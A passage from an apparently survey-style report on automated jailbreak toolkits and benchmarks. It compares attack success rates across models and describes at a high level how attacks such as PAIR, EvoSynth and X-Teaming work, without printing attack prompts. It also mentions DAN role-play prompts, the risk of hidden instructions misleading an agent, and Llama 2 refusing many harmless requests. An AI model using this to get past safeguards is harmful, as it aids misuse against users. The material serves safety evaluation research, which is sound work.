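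The ASRs vary much more than the order. DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR above 20% in PandaGuard, 50% in TeleAI-Safety and 72% in OpenRT. Both PandaGuard and OpenRT counted an attack as successful only if it received the judge's top score, but PandaGuard used Llama-3.1-8B to write attack prompts, while OpenRT used the far more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 and included newer attacks.

Newer models were not consistently safer. Shen and colleagues found that the spread between models grew over time and that some Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5. They conclude that safety depends on deliberate work by the developer and does not come automatically with greater capability.

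Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason step by step may weaken its safety, because DeepSeek-R1 had a higher ASR than Llama 3.1 (50% against 31%). This is weak evidence, since the two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had the second-lowest ASR of the 14.

### OpenRT's scores

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They left out the two white-box attacks. They ran 35 attacks on the ten models that accept images, and the 26 of these that use only text on the other ten. They report an average ASR of 49.14% across the 20 models, although the averages in their tables give about 48.5%. Rates for individual models ranged from 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.46% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

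The table below separates the ten text attacks that EasyJailbreak already supported from the 16 others. OpenRT's "TreeAttack" is TAP, since Wang and colleagues cite the TAP paper for it. The ten older attacks all date from 2023, and nearly all of the others date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | All attacks | Ten older text attacks | 16 other text attacks | Nine image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.4% | 5.6% | 15.1% | 19.2% |
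| GPT-5.2 | 22.9% | 13.8% | 33.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 33.3% | 23.7% | 40.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.7% | 31.0% | 41.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 37.6% | 20.6% | 48.3% | – |
| MiniMax-M2 | 39.0% | 30.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.9% | 41.1% | 44.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 41.9% | 39.6% | 43.3% | – |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 43.4% | 31.5% | 50.9% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.6% | 42.7% | 50.3% | 48.0% |
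| Qwen3-235B | 49.2% | 51.2% | 48.0% | – |
| GLM-4.6 | 52.4% | 43.5% | 57.9% | – |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.1% | 47.7% | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.3% | 62.2% | 59.3% | 48.3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 62.5% | 60.2% | 64.0% | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | 62.8% | 71.8% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 66.2% | 70.0% | 63.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% | 82.6% | 65.6% | – |
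| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.5% | 76.7% | 69.8% | – |

The older attacks mostly fail on the best-protected models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, five of the ten older attacks didn't succeed on a single request. On the seven models where the older attacks averaged higher than the newer ones, including Mistral Large 3 and both DeepSeek models, an attacker would have had little need for newer methods. EasyJailbreak's attacks can therefore still identify a poorly protected model, but a low success rate for them is weaker evidence of how well a model would withstand newer attacks.

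PAIR has held up best. It averaged 76% across the 20 models, the fifth-highest figure among the 26 text attacks, while AutoDAN averaged 30% and MultiLingual 15%. PAIR uses another language model to write its prompts, so it can improve when that model does. OpenRT used DeepSeek-V3.2 for this, which was released after PAIR.

The strongest attack in OpenRT was EvoSynth, in which several agents write and improve attack programs. It succeeded on every request for 18 of the 20 models, on 99% for GPT-5.2 and on 74% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Members of the OpenRT team created EvoSynth, but removing it would lower the average across the 20 models by only about two points. Members of the TeleAI-Safety team also created an attack they tested, Morpheus, which had the highest ASR on seven of the nine commercial models in the TeleAI-Safety benchmark.

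Multi-turn attacks were among both the strongest and the weakest in Wang and colleagues' tests, although the paper concludes that adaptive, multi-turn attacks now dominate and that fixed, single-turn ones increasingly fail. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack in which several agents plan a conversation, averaged 89% success, while RedQueen, also multi-turn, averaged only 9%. Mousetrap, a single-turn attack, succeeded on no requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 but on 97.5% of those to GPT-5.2, so a toolkit without it would have missed one of GPT-5.2's worst weaknesses.

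They also warn that images often get around safeguards built for text. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 fit this warning, since an image attack called MML succeeded on 75% of requests, slightly more than EvoSynth. But the image attacks had a lower average ASR than the text attacks on eight of the ten models that accept images.

### Scores that may reflect faults in the software

Some of the low attack success rates (ASRs) in OpenRT are hard to explain by a model's resistance. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, had an ASR of 21.5% on GPT-5.2 but 0.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash is far more vulnerable than GPT-5.2 to most other attacks. ActorAttack, a multi-turn method, had an ASR of only 0.5% on Mistral Large 3, compared with 65% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

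OpenRT's error handling could produce results like these. If an attack crashes on a request, the orchestrator logs the error, records the attack as unsuccessful and moves on. This keeps a long experiment running, but a software fault can make a model look safer. Wang and colleagues do not report how many attempts ended this way. Reporting crashes separately from failed attacks would show whether crashes explain the results.

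OpenRT's diversity measure, which compares each attack's successful prompts with one another, has a related problem. Wang and colleagues report that Rainbow Teaming's prompts against GPT-5.2 were virtually identical. But its ASR on that model was 0.5%, or one request in 200, so there was probably only one successful prompt and nothing to compare it with.

### Giving every attack the same number of tries

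The attacks in OpenRT used very different amounts of computing. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made 9,705 model calls, used 9.44 million tokens and reached an ASR of 11%. X-Teaming used about 1.6 to 3.3 million tokens and reached an ASR of 75.5%. If these totals cover all 200 requests, GPTFuzzer used about 430,000 tokens per success and X-Teaming about 11,000 to 22,000.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by limiting most attacks to 100 calls to the victim model per request. Three template attacks used at most eight calls because they had no more prompts to try. The team, mainly from Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared 11 black-box attacks on four open-weight models and GPT-4o. They used the same HarmBench requests as OpenRT, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge.

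The limit affected which attack did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP beat Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Best-of-N only makes random changes to a prompt, but its average ASR of 81.3% was higher than that of every attack that uses a language model to write prompts, except ReNeLLM.

ReNeLLM, one of the ten older attacks, came first with an average ASR of 98.7%, and it needed only about four calls to the victim model per request. But it also made many calls to the model that writes its prompts, which don't count toward a limit on victim calls. In OpenRT, ReNeLLM averaged 31% and ranked eighth of the ten older attacks. The two benchmarks share no victim models and used different judges, so the limit on calls can't explain the whole difference.

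He and colleagues also tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only in a separate evaluation of their own attack. That evaluation used a limit of 20 calls and a different judge, so its results aren't directly comparable with OpenRT's.

OpenRT can also test whether a new training method makes a model safer. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on OpenRT, ran 27 of its attacks on three Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b. Their method trains a model's internal representations to group moral concepts more as people do. It lowered the ASR of 19 to 23 attacks, depending on the model. A standard method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, using the same moral judgments, raised the ASR of 22 to 24. Testing the attacks separately also showed which ones the new method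 didn't help against, four to eight per model.

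## Turning published attacks into code automatically

Developers add attacks by hand to every toolkit described so far. For each new attack, an engineer has to read the paper, rewrite the method to fit the toolkit, and check that the new version behaves like the original. Researchers publish attacks faster than developers can do this. *Jailbreak Foundry*, which presents a system for automating the work, reports that one curated list contains 258 jailbreak papers for 2022 to 2024. OpenRT, the largest of the hand-built Chinese toolkits, has 37 attacks. Collections also become outdated, as OpenRT's results for the older attacks showed.

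Published code often needs work before it runs. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code of language-model safety benchmarks, allowing up to four hours of setup and debugging for each. Only 39% of the repositories ran without changes, and 16% had flawless installation guides. Some failed because OpenAI had changed its Python library and the repository didn't specify which version it needed. Each user then has to find a fix, and different fixes can produce different results.

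### From paper to module

A group from Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne released Jailbreak Foundry in February 2026. They revised the paper in July and presented it that month at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in the session *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*. The system has a shared library, three AI agents that write attack modules, and a fixed harness that tests the modules.

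The library contains the code every attack needs, such as model connections, data loading, logging and cost tracking. Each module contains only the code specific to one attack, and all modules use the same input and output formats.

The agents divide the work of writing a module:

- The planner reads the paper, including its appendices, and any code its authors released. It writes a detailed specification of the attack's steps and default settings.
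- The coder turns the specification into a module and runs a short test to check that it works at all.
- The auditor compares the module with the specification, without running it, and sends back a list of faults.

The coder and auditor repeat their steps until the auditor finds no departures from the specification or they reach a fixed limit on rounds. If they reach the limit, the system keeps the best version so far. The system then runs the module in conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper and compares the module's attack success rate (ASR) with the paper's.

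The coder and auditor work from the specification instead of the paper, so they are unlikely to notice if the planner has misread something. The team tested this on three attacks by switching one agent at a time to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. With Kimi as the planner, the ASR of the reproduced GTA attack fell from 100% to 46%, and that of ReNeLLM from 72.4% to 54%. Removing the planner lowered GTA's ASR by only 6 points, so a poor specification did more harm than none. Switching the coder or the auditor never changed an ASR by more than about 8 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

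### Time and code saved

The agents took 28.2 minutes on average to produce a module, ranging from 3 to 96 minutes. This time covers planning, coding, testing and auditing, but not the later run that compares the module with the published result. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack, most of them from cached text that the models had already processed.

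The team also reports that 82.5% of the code was reused. To calculate this, they counted the library's 2,014 lines as part of every attack:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{2{,}014}{2{,}014 + \text{lines specific to the attack}}$$

By this measure, a 101-line module has 95% reuse and a 1,385-line module has 59%. A longer library would raise the percentage even if it saved no extra work.

For the 22 attacks with usable code, the modules contain 9,549 lines, 58% fewer than the 22,714 in the original repositories. Nearly all of the reduction seems to come from code outside the core method. In the three attacks that the team examined separately, the core shrank from 218 lines to 202 in one, from 938 to 810 in another, and not at all in the third. EasyJailbreak's recipes showed a similar pattern.

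### How closely the modules match the papers

The team reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers, counting variants separately. On average, the reproduced ASR was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in that average, so the gap for a single attack can be much larger. SATA-MLM's reproduced ASR was 20 points above the published figure, while ISA's was 16 points below.

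The mean absolute gap ignores direction and so avoids this problem. If *r*ᵢ is the reproduced ASR of attack *i* and *p*ᵢ the published one, the two measures are:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - p_i) \qquad \text{mean absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert r_i - p_i\rvert$$

The mean absolute gap between the reproduced and published ASRs for the 30 attacks is 5.7 points, based on the differences printed in the team's results. Three of those differences don't match the ASRs beside them, and correcting them gives 5.9. Eighteen reproductions came within 5 points of the published figure, six were between 5 and 10 points away, and six were more than 10 points away. Chance explains some of these gaps. In a test with 50 requests, an ASR of 84%, the average of the published figures, would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

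Splitting the attacks by whether the planner had usable code shows two opposite tendencies behind the small mean:

| Attacks | Number | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| From the paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| All | 30 | +0.3 | 5.9 |

The team also brought the mean closer to zero by repairing attacks selectively. They gave an extra round of revision to six attacks that had fallen well short of their published ASRs, which cut the average shortfall for those six from 16.2 points to 7.6. They did not give one to any of the four attacks that exceeded their published ASRs by more than 10 points. Without the extra round, the overall mean would have been roughly −1.5.

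Two quite different attacks can both score 100% on a weak model, so a matching ASR does not prove that a module carries out the same attack as the original. The team therefore also compared one module's behavior with the original attack's on three requests, inspected 50 prompts from another, and scored four modules against eight criteria, such as the order of steps and the number of attempts. All four passed, scoring between 12 and 16 out of 16. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes these checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules".

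One of the four was ReNeLLM, whose reproduction scored 13.5 points above the published figure. The review found only minor differences in the code, so much of that gap may have other causes. Commercial models change over time, for example, and the team used GPT-4o as judge where the original judge was unavailable or impractical, including for three attacks that people had judged in the original papers.

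### What the original code adds

To measure the value of released code, the team reproduced five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and its code. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The published papers reported a mean of 77.0%. The agents read the code but did not run it.

Code raised the ASR by about 5 points for EquaCode and ABJ, 10 for SATA-ELP, 35 for SATA-MLM and 49 for GTA. The team found that the code mostly supplied details that papers leave out, such as default settings, exact prompt formats, or what to do when a step fails. The more complicated attacks depend on many such details.

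The team chose these five attacks partly because their reproductions had exceeded the published results by wide margins, so they are not typical. This helps explain how the copies could outperform the originals by 9 points on average. The eight attacks that never had usable code also did better than the comparison would suggest, falling only 4.5 points short on average. A paper can evidently be enough to reproduce a simple attack, but for a complicated one a low ASR may reflect missing details more than a weak method, as it may when someone rebuilds an attack by hand.

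### Thirty attacks on ten models

The harness ran all 30 modules against ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Mean ASRs ranged from 78.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, to 9.13% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-4o averaged 74.5% and Qwen3-14B 71.4%. Three of the models show how differently the attacks can be spread around a mean:

| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never succeeded |
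|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was weak against all the attacks, so its mean attack success rate (ASR) is a fairly good summary. The mean for GPT-OSS-120B is misleading because half of the attacks never worked on it, while Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and RTS-Attack on 51.1%. An attacker can choose the method, so the highest ASR is a better measure than the mean of what a determined attacker could achieve.

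Mousetrap and RTS-Attack together account for almost half of GPT-OSS-120B's mean, which would fall to about 5% without them. A toolkit that stopped adding attacks in 2024 would include neither.

The team's broader conclusions about types of attack are less secure. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variants averaged 50.9%, while those that revise a prompt using the victim's replies averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, at 45.0% and 71.5%. *Jailbreak Foundry* concludes that the best strategy depends on the victim. But the first group has only five attacks, and two of them, variants from a single paper, scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 23.5%, slightly below the group that uses feedback, so the reversal on GPT-5.1 depends on one paper's method.

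### Limits of the test

A fixed harness avoids some of the comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues call "apples-to-oranges". The accuracy of each attack success rate still depends on the judge, however, and Jailbreak Foundry's main results use only one judge.

Naming GPT-4o as the judge does not specify the judging method, which also affects the verdicts. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) gave five judging methods the same underlying model and compared their verdicts with human labels. On JailMeter's 330 labeled responses, JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions, agreed with people 95.2% of the time and accepted 3.9% of the failures. JailbreakBench's method, which asks for a single verdict, agreed 85.5% of the time, and only 64.7% of the responses it accepted were real successes. The JADES team also built the other dataset in the comparison,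 but JADES came first on both. A different judge could also change the ranking of the 30 attacks, as happened in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

GPT-4o was one of the ten victims and also the judge, so it graded its own responses. For 19 of the 30 attacks, it was also the victim in the original setting that the team matched. Researchers tend to refine an attack on the model they are testing, which may partly explain GPT-4o's high ASR. The rules in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* exclude any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, because it could be at an unfair disadvantage. Version 1.1 will also check candidates against a list of the models used as judges.

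The attacks also had different numbers of attempts, because the team kept the settings from each paper. This makes the reproduction more faithful but the comparison between attacks less fair. Extra attempts can raise an ASR even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model, and their language-model judge found no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge found successes on half of the requests. Jailbreak Foundry's team measured how many tokens each attack used, and found that PAIR and GTA used far more than some attacks with similar results. They leave comparisons under a fixed budget to future work.

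All 30 attacks come from papers that tested them on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so methods tested only on other data are missing. The attacks use only text, and none needs a model's gradients, which leaves out GCG and AutoDAN. The collection includes only four of EasyJailbreak's 12 attacks. The library has a place for defenses, but the team has not yet tested any.

Some manual work remains because the agents cannot change the shared library, so an engineer has to extend it for any attack that doesn't fit. The planner reads papers and code from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions meant to mislead it. The team lists stronger protection against this as future work. Researchers can submit attacks to a public leaderboard, but the team has not yet built its planned pipeline for finding and adding new papers automatically. The newest of the 30 attacks dates from December 2025.

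### An extension to image generators

In *PIXJAIL*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize the restriction to text. One of them also works at Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so the criticism isn't entirely independent. They built a similar system for attacks on text-to-image models. Such an attack may have to get past a filter on the prompt and another on the finished image, and a judge then has to interpret the image. The system's agents therefore rebuild each paper's test procedure as well as its attack. They can also consult a record of earlier reproductions, including failures.

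Sheng and colleagues reproduced 11 attacks with an average error of 2.1% and a median of zero. The average was 1.2% for the seven attacks with official code, which implies about 3.7% for the other four. Their extra round of revision can also correct an attack that scores too high, which Jailbreak Foundry's cannot. The system keeps the revised version only if its ASR is at least as close to the published one as the previous version's was. A low error is therefore partly a result of this selection, and if the published figure was wrong, the system will tend to keep a version that reproduces the mistake.

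### The team's statement on misuse

Jailbreak Foundry acknowledges that making known attacks easier to rebuild and run at scale could also help people misuse them. It calls for responsible release and says the system is intended for safety research and authorized red teaming. The team's conference slides say that the system is "not a prompt cookbook or a deployment guide for attacks" and that the team does not publish operational recipes. The same slides link to public code and invite others to submit attacks.

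MLCommons is more restrictive with its benchmark. Its staff review each attack's documentation before including the attack, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes the attacks only in general terms, to avoid helping anyone reproduce them or tune a model to the test. This leaves outsiders with less to misuse, but they also cannot check the attack code, which an open release would allow.

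## How HarmBench, JailbreakBench, garak and PyRIT differ in design

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are benchmarks with fixed test requests and a fixed judge, so readers can compare scores across attacks. garak and PyRIT are tools for security staff to find weaknesses in a particular system, and users can swap nearly every part of them. EasyJailbreak falls in between. It has a standard cycle for running an attack, but users choose their own requests and judges. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) makes a similar distinction, observing that benchmarks "focus on measurement rather than the operational workflow" of red teaming.

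### HarmBench

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, developed HarmBench with three universities and Microsoft, and released it in February 2024. It has 510 test requests, which the project calls behaviors. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's requests by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. They tried to leave out anything that many people would ask for innocently, and they wanted a good share of requests where a model would help more than a search engine could. To check this, one of them spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of several sets. That search found answers to half of the AdvBench requests but to none of HarmBench's contextual ones. The gap is wide, but this was a small test by one person.

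A HarmBench test has three steps:

1. The attack receives a request and writes one or more prompts for it.
2. The victim model answers each prompt with up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, so that the same prompt should give the same answer.
3. A classifier decides whether each answer carries out the request.

HarmBench's main classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to judge responses. For copyright requests, HarmBench instead compares hashes, short digital fingerprints of a text, so the project could publish the test without publishing the protected passages. A response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if, for example, the code it wrote doesn't run. This standard separates a model's willingness from its ability and is looser than JailMeter's.

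Mazeika and colleagues also tested candidate judges on three kinds of hard-to-judge response: a refusal that turns into compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many of the judges then in use made mistakes on these.

HarmBench users supply the attack, the target model and any defense. Its first study ran 18 attacks on 33 models. The attacks came from 12 papers and included three versions of GCG and two of TAP, so there were somewhat fewer distinct methods. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, but all the models were vulnerable to at least one attack.

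### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench, from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, followed in April 2024. It is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of the requests, 55 were new, 18 came from AdvBench, and 27 came from HarmBench and a related competition.

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless requests show whether a model or defense blocks attacks by refusing everything, and the maintainers flag any that refuses more than 90% of them. With no defense added, Llama 2 refused over 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Llama 2 may therefore resist jailbreaks partly because it refuses many requests of any kind.

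JailbreakBench differs most from HarmBench in how it handles attacks. Submitters run any attack code they like and send in the prompts it produces. Chao and colleagues chose not to standardize this code because they expect a competent attacker to adapt the method to each defense. A public repository stores the prompts with the target model's responses, the judge's verdicts, and details such as the number of queries, so anyone can check or rescore a result without rerunning the attack. Chao and colleagues showed their prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing.

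JailbreakBench's judge is Llama-3-70B with a fixed set of instructions. It matched the majority vote of three human experts on 90.7% of 300 labeled examples, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4. JailbreakBench uses Llama because its weights are public, so nobody can change the judge without notice. Submitters may not use this judge inside their own attacks, and the maintainers may inspect the prompts by hand for false positives.

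A leaderboard shows each attack's success rate, its average number of queries and how much access to the model it needs. These were the first results:

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| AIM, a popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

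The attacks also differ widely in how many queries they need, which success rates don't show. On Vicuna, PAIR needed 34 queries on average and GCG about 256,000. Random search needed only two, but that figure excludes the queries used to prepare its template and find a good starting point.

JailbreakBench prohibits attacks from changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or writing the opening of the model's reply, and it covers only text.

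### garak

garak is a command-line scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modeled it on Nmap, a program that finds the devices on a network by sending out data and analyzing what comes back. garak does something similar with prompts. Its main parts are:

- **Generators** connect garak to the system under test. The name is confusing at first, but the victim is the part that generates text.
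- **Probes** send prompts, each probe looking for a single kind of weakness.
- **Detectors** check the responses for that weakness.
- **Buffs** alter prompts on the way, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them.

Jailbreaks are only one of its subjects. The current project page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, counts more than 190 probes and lists jailbreaks as one of seven groups. Others look for leaked training data, false claims, or recommendations of software packages that don't exist. (A criminal could register such a package under the invented name and fill it with malicious code.)

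Many probes work through a fixed list of prompts, but some adapt to the replies. An early adaptive probe conversed with the target model using a small GPT-2 model trained on conversations that had led other models into toxic language. It drew toxic replies from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B.

Some of garak's detectors search for key phrases. For "DAN" prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules, the detector looks for the character's name or an announcement that the jailbreak worked. A match shows that the model played along, but not that it gave a harmful answer, which is what judges in HarmBench and JailbreakBench assess. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors recognize only the problem they were written for. garak also includes trained classifiers for problems such as toxicity.

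The garak paper argues that no score means the same thing in every setting, because whether a response is a failure depends on what the system's operator wants to allow. By this reasoning, a model with no policy can't violate one. The paper calls it "pointless to attempt to treat garak results as a benchmark".

### PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's own products. Microsoft (2024) announced it that February. The team already had Counterfit, a tool released in 2021, but had built it for an older kind of machine learning and found that it didn't suit generative AI. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), there were too many possible attack strategies to cover by hand, and PyRIT let the team move from fully manual probing to work supported by automation.

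Microsoft's documentation describes these main parts:

- **Targets** are whatever receives a prompt, such as a model, a website or a complete application.
- **Converters** transform prompts, including into audio, images or video.
- **Attacks** decide what to send and when, over one turn or several.
- **Scorers** rate the responses, as true or false, on a scale or by category.
- **Memory** is a database of every conversation, score and result.

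In the simplest case, a PyRIT attack passes a prompt through the converters, sends it to the target and has the reply scored. According to Microsoft's contributor guide, users can also stack converters, give an attack several targets, or have a scorer use a target of its own. A language model that judges replies is therefore a target too, and a user can replace it like any other.

PyRIT emphasizes stored conversations more than HarmBench, JailbreakBench or garak do. Red teams usually have to show engineers what was said and in what order, while a benchmark can reduce each conversation to a verdict. PyRIT also has a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for people who want to test a system by hand and keep a record.

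PyRIT is only partly open-ended. Its "scenarios" combine attack strategies and datasets into assessments of subjects such as harmful content and data leakage. Microsoft describes these assessments as standardized and repeatable. A team can run the same scenario on each new version of a product.

### How the parts correspond

The table below shows which part of each project does the work of EasyJailbreak's four components.

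| EasyJailbreak | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Mutator | No counterpart | No counterpart | Buff | Converter |
| Constraint | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Evaluator | Trained classifier, or hash comparison for copyright | Llama-3-70B with fixed instructions | Detector | Scorer |

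"No counterpart" means that the project has no separate, shared part for that step, though an individual attack may still carry it out. For example, EasyJailbreak, HarmBench, garak and PyRIT all include TAP. EasyJailbreak spreads TAP's search over all four components, while HarmBench runs it inside a single attack, garak inside a probe, and PyRIT inside an attack that can also call scorers.

The Evaluator is the only EasyJailbreak component with a counterpart in all four projects, since each needs a way to tell success from failure. Buffs in garak and converters in PyRIT resemble Mutators, but they normally change a prompt before it is sent, without using earlier replies. In EasyJailbreak's search recipes, a Mutator works on prompts that have already done well.

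The projects use some of the same terms for different things. garak also has "evaluators," but these turn the detectors' results into scores for the report. Its "harness" decides which probes to run and which detectors to pair them with but, unlike Jailbreak Foundry's harness, doesn't hold data and settings constant across attacks.

EasyJailbreak also lacks JailbreakBench's harmless requests and leaderboard, garak's grouping of results by type of risk, and PyRIT's searchable record of conversations.

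### One request in three systems

Suppose a victim model refuses a harmful request when asked plainly, and answers only the last of ten jailbreak prompts that carry the same request. EasyJailbreak, HarmBench and garak would report this quite differently, even if their judges agreed on every response.

An EasyJailbreak recipe that searches for a working prompt would repeat its cycle until the tenth prompt succeeded. The report would then list the request as a success, along with the prompt, the response and the verdict. The user learns which prompt gets past the safeguards, and the nine failures matter mainly as a measure of how many attempts the search took.

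Suppose the attack submits all ten prompts to HarmBench. The target model answers each one, the classifier counts one answer as a success, and the attack success rate for this request is 10%. HarmBench combines the rates for all the requests into a score that can be compared with those of other attacks on the same model. An attack that tested the prompts itself and submitted only the tenth, which succeeded, would score 100% on the request. So even with the requests, response length and judge fixed, the score depends on how much an attack filters its prompts before the test begins.

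garak starts from the probe. The user normally chooses a type of weakness, and the prompts come with it. If a probe contained these ten prompts, garak would send each of them five times by default, making 50 responses. Assume that the tenth prompt works every time and the others never do. The summary line would show 45 acceptable responses out of 50, a failure rate of 10%, and the word FAIL. garak would also write a full log, a "hit log" of the five failures, and a web page that can group the probes under headings such as the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks. The user comes away with a list of weaknesses to look into.

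The HarmBench and garak figures are both 10% here, but HarmBench's describes one attack on one request, while garak's combines results across prompts and repetitions. garak's figure would also be 10% if half of the prompts had each worked once in five tries.

### The trade-off between fixed and replaceable parts

| Project | Fixed | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests, judges, response length, way of generating answers | Attack, victim model, defense |
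| JailbreakBench | Requests, judge, system prompts, way of generating answers | Attack, defense; more models on request |
| EasyJailbreak | The order of the steps | Requests, seeds, models, all four components |
| garak | The order of the steps; the prompts inside each ready-made probe | Choice of probes, detectors, buffs and generators |
| PyRIT | The way parts connect; the contents of ready-made scenarios | Prompts, attacks, targets, converters, scorers |

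Fixing more of the test setup makes a project's own scores easier to compare with each other, but not with another project's scores. GCG's success rate on the small Llama 2 chat model was 46% in EasyJailbreak's benchmark, 31.8% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both offered a standard, yet their figures differ by a factor of about ten. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's low GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. JailbreakBench also cuts responses off after 150 tokens by default, while HarmBench allows 512.

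When a benchmark uses one fixed judge, every evaluation is subject to that judge's errors. Chao and colleagues tested HarmBench's classifier on their own labeled examples, and it wrongly counted as successful attacks 26.8% of the responses that people had marked as harmless. Many of these errors came from ordinary questions that only sound dangerous, probably because the classifier checks whether a response does what the request asked, and a helpful answer to a harmless question does. HarmBench contains no harmless questions, so this problem would rarely appear there, but it could be serious if the classifier were used on other data.

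Fixed tests also become outdated, some parts faster than others. Derczynski and colleagues describe a "rot" in prompt collections. As developers fix the specific problems a collection contains, scores improve, but the collection reflects less and less of how models behave in the world. The prompts may also end up in training data. By April 2024, the AIM template already failed on every request to the two OpenAI models. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had blocked it because of its popularity.

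The requests have stayed useful for longer because new attacks can reuse them. When Wang and colleagues used HarmBench's standard requests in OpenRT, the requests still separated strong models from weak ones. JailbreakBench's four original victim models have aged much worse, since the newest dates from January 2024.

People may also be tempted to tune their work to a public, unchanging test. HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and forbids tuning on the other 410, but it can't enforce this because all the requests are public. JailbreakBench bans using its judge inside an attack, but can enforce this only through manual checks.

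For HarmBench's own defense, Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a constantly updated set of GCG prompts. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against the small Llama 2 model. They reported that the benefit was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. A leaderboard that tested only GCG would therefore have made the model look far safer than it was.

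Replaceable parts avoid some of these problems. A user can add last week's attack, or a judge that reflects the rules of a particular company. The price is that results can change when the model hasn't. In December 2024, NVIDIA's instructions for garak gave ten responses per prompt as the default. The current default is five. garak marks a probe as failed if any response is bad, so if each response independently has a chance *p* of being bad, the chance of a FAIL is:

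$$P(\text{FAIL}) = 1 - (1-p)^{mk}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts and *k* the number of responses to each. With 20 prompts and a 1% chance that any given response is bad, the chance of a FAIL is about 87% under the old default and 63% under the new one. The expected failure rate is 1% under both, so it is the safer figure to compare. It is still comparable only if the probes and detectors have stayed the same.

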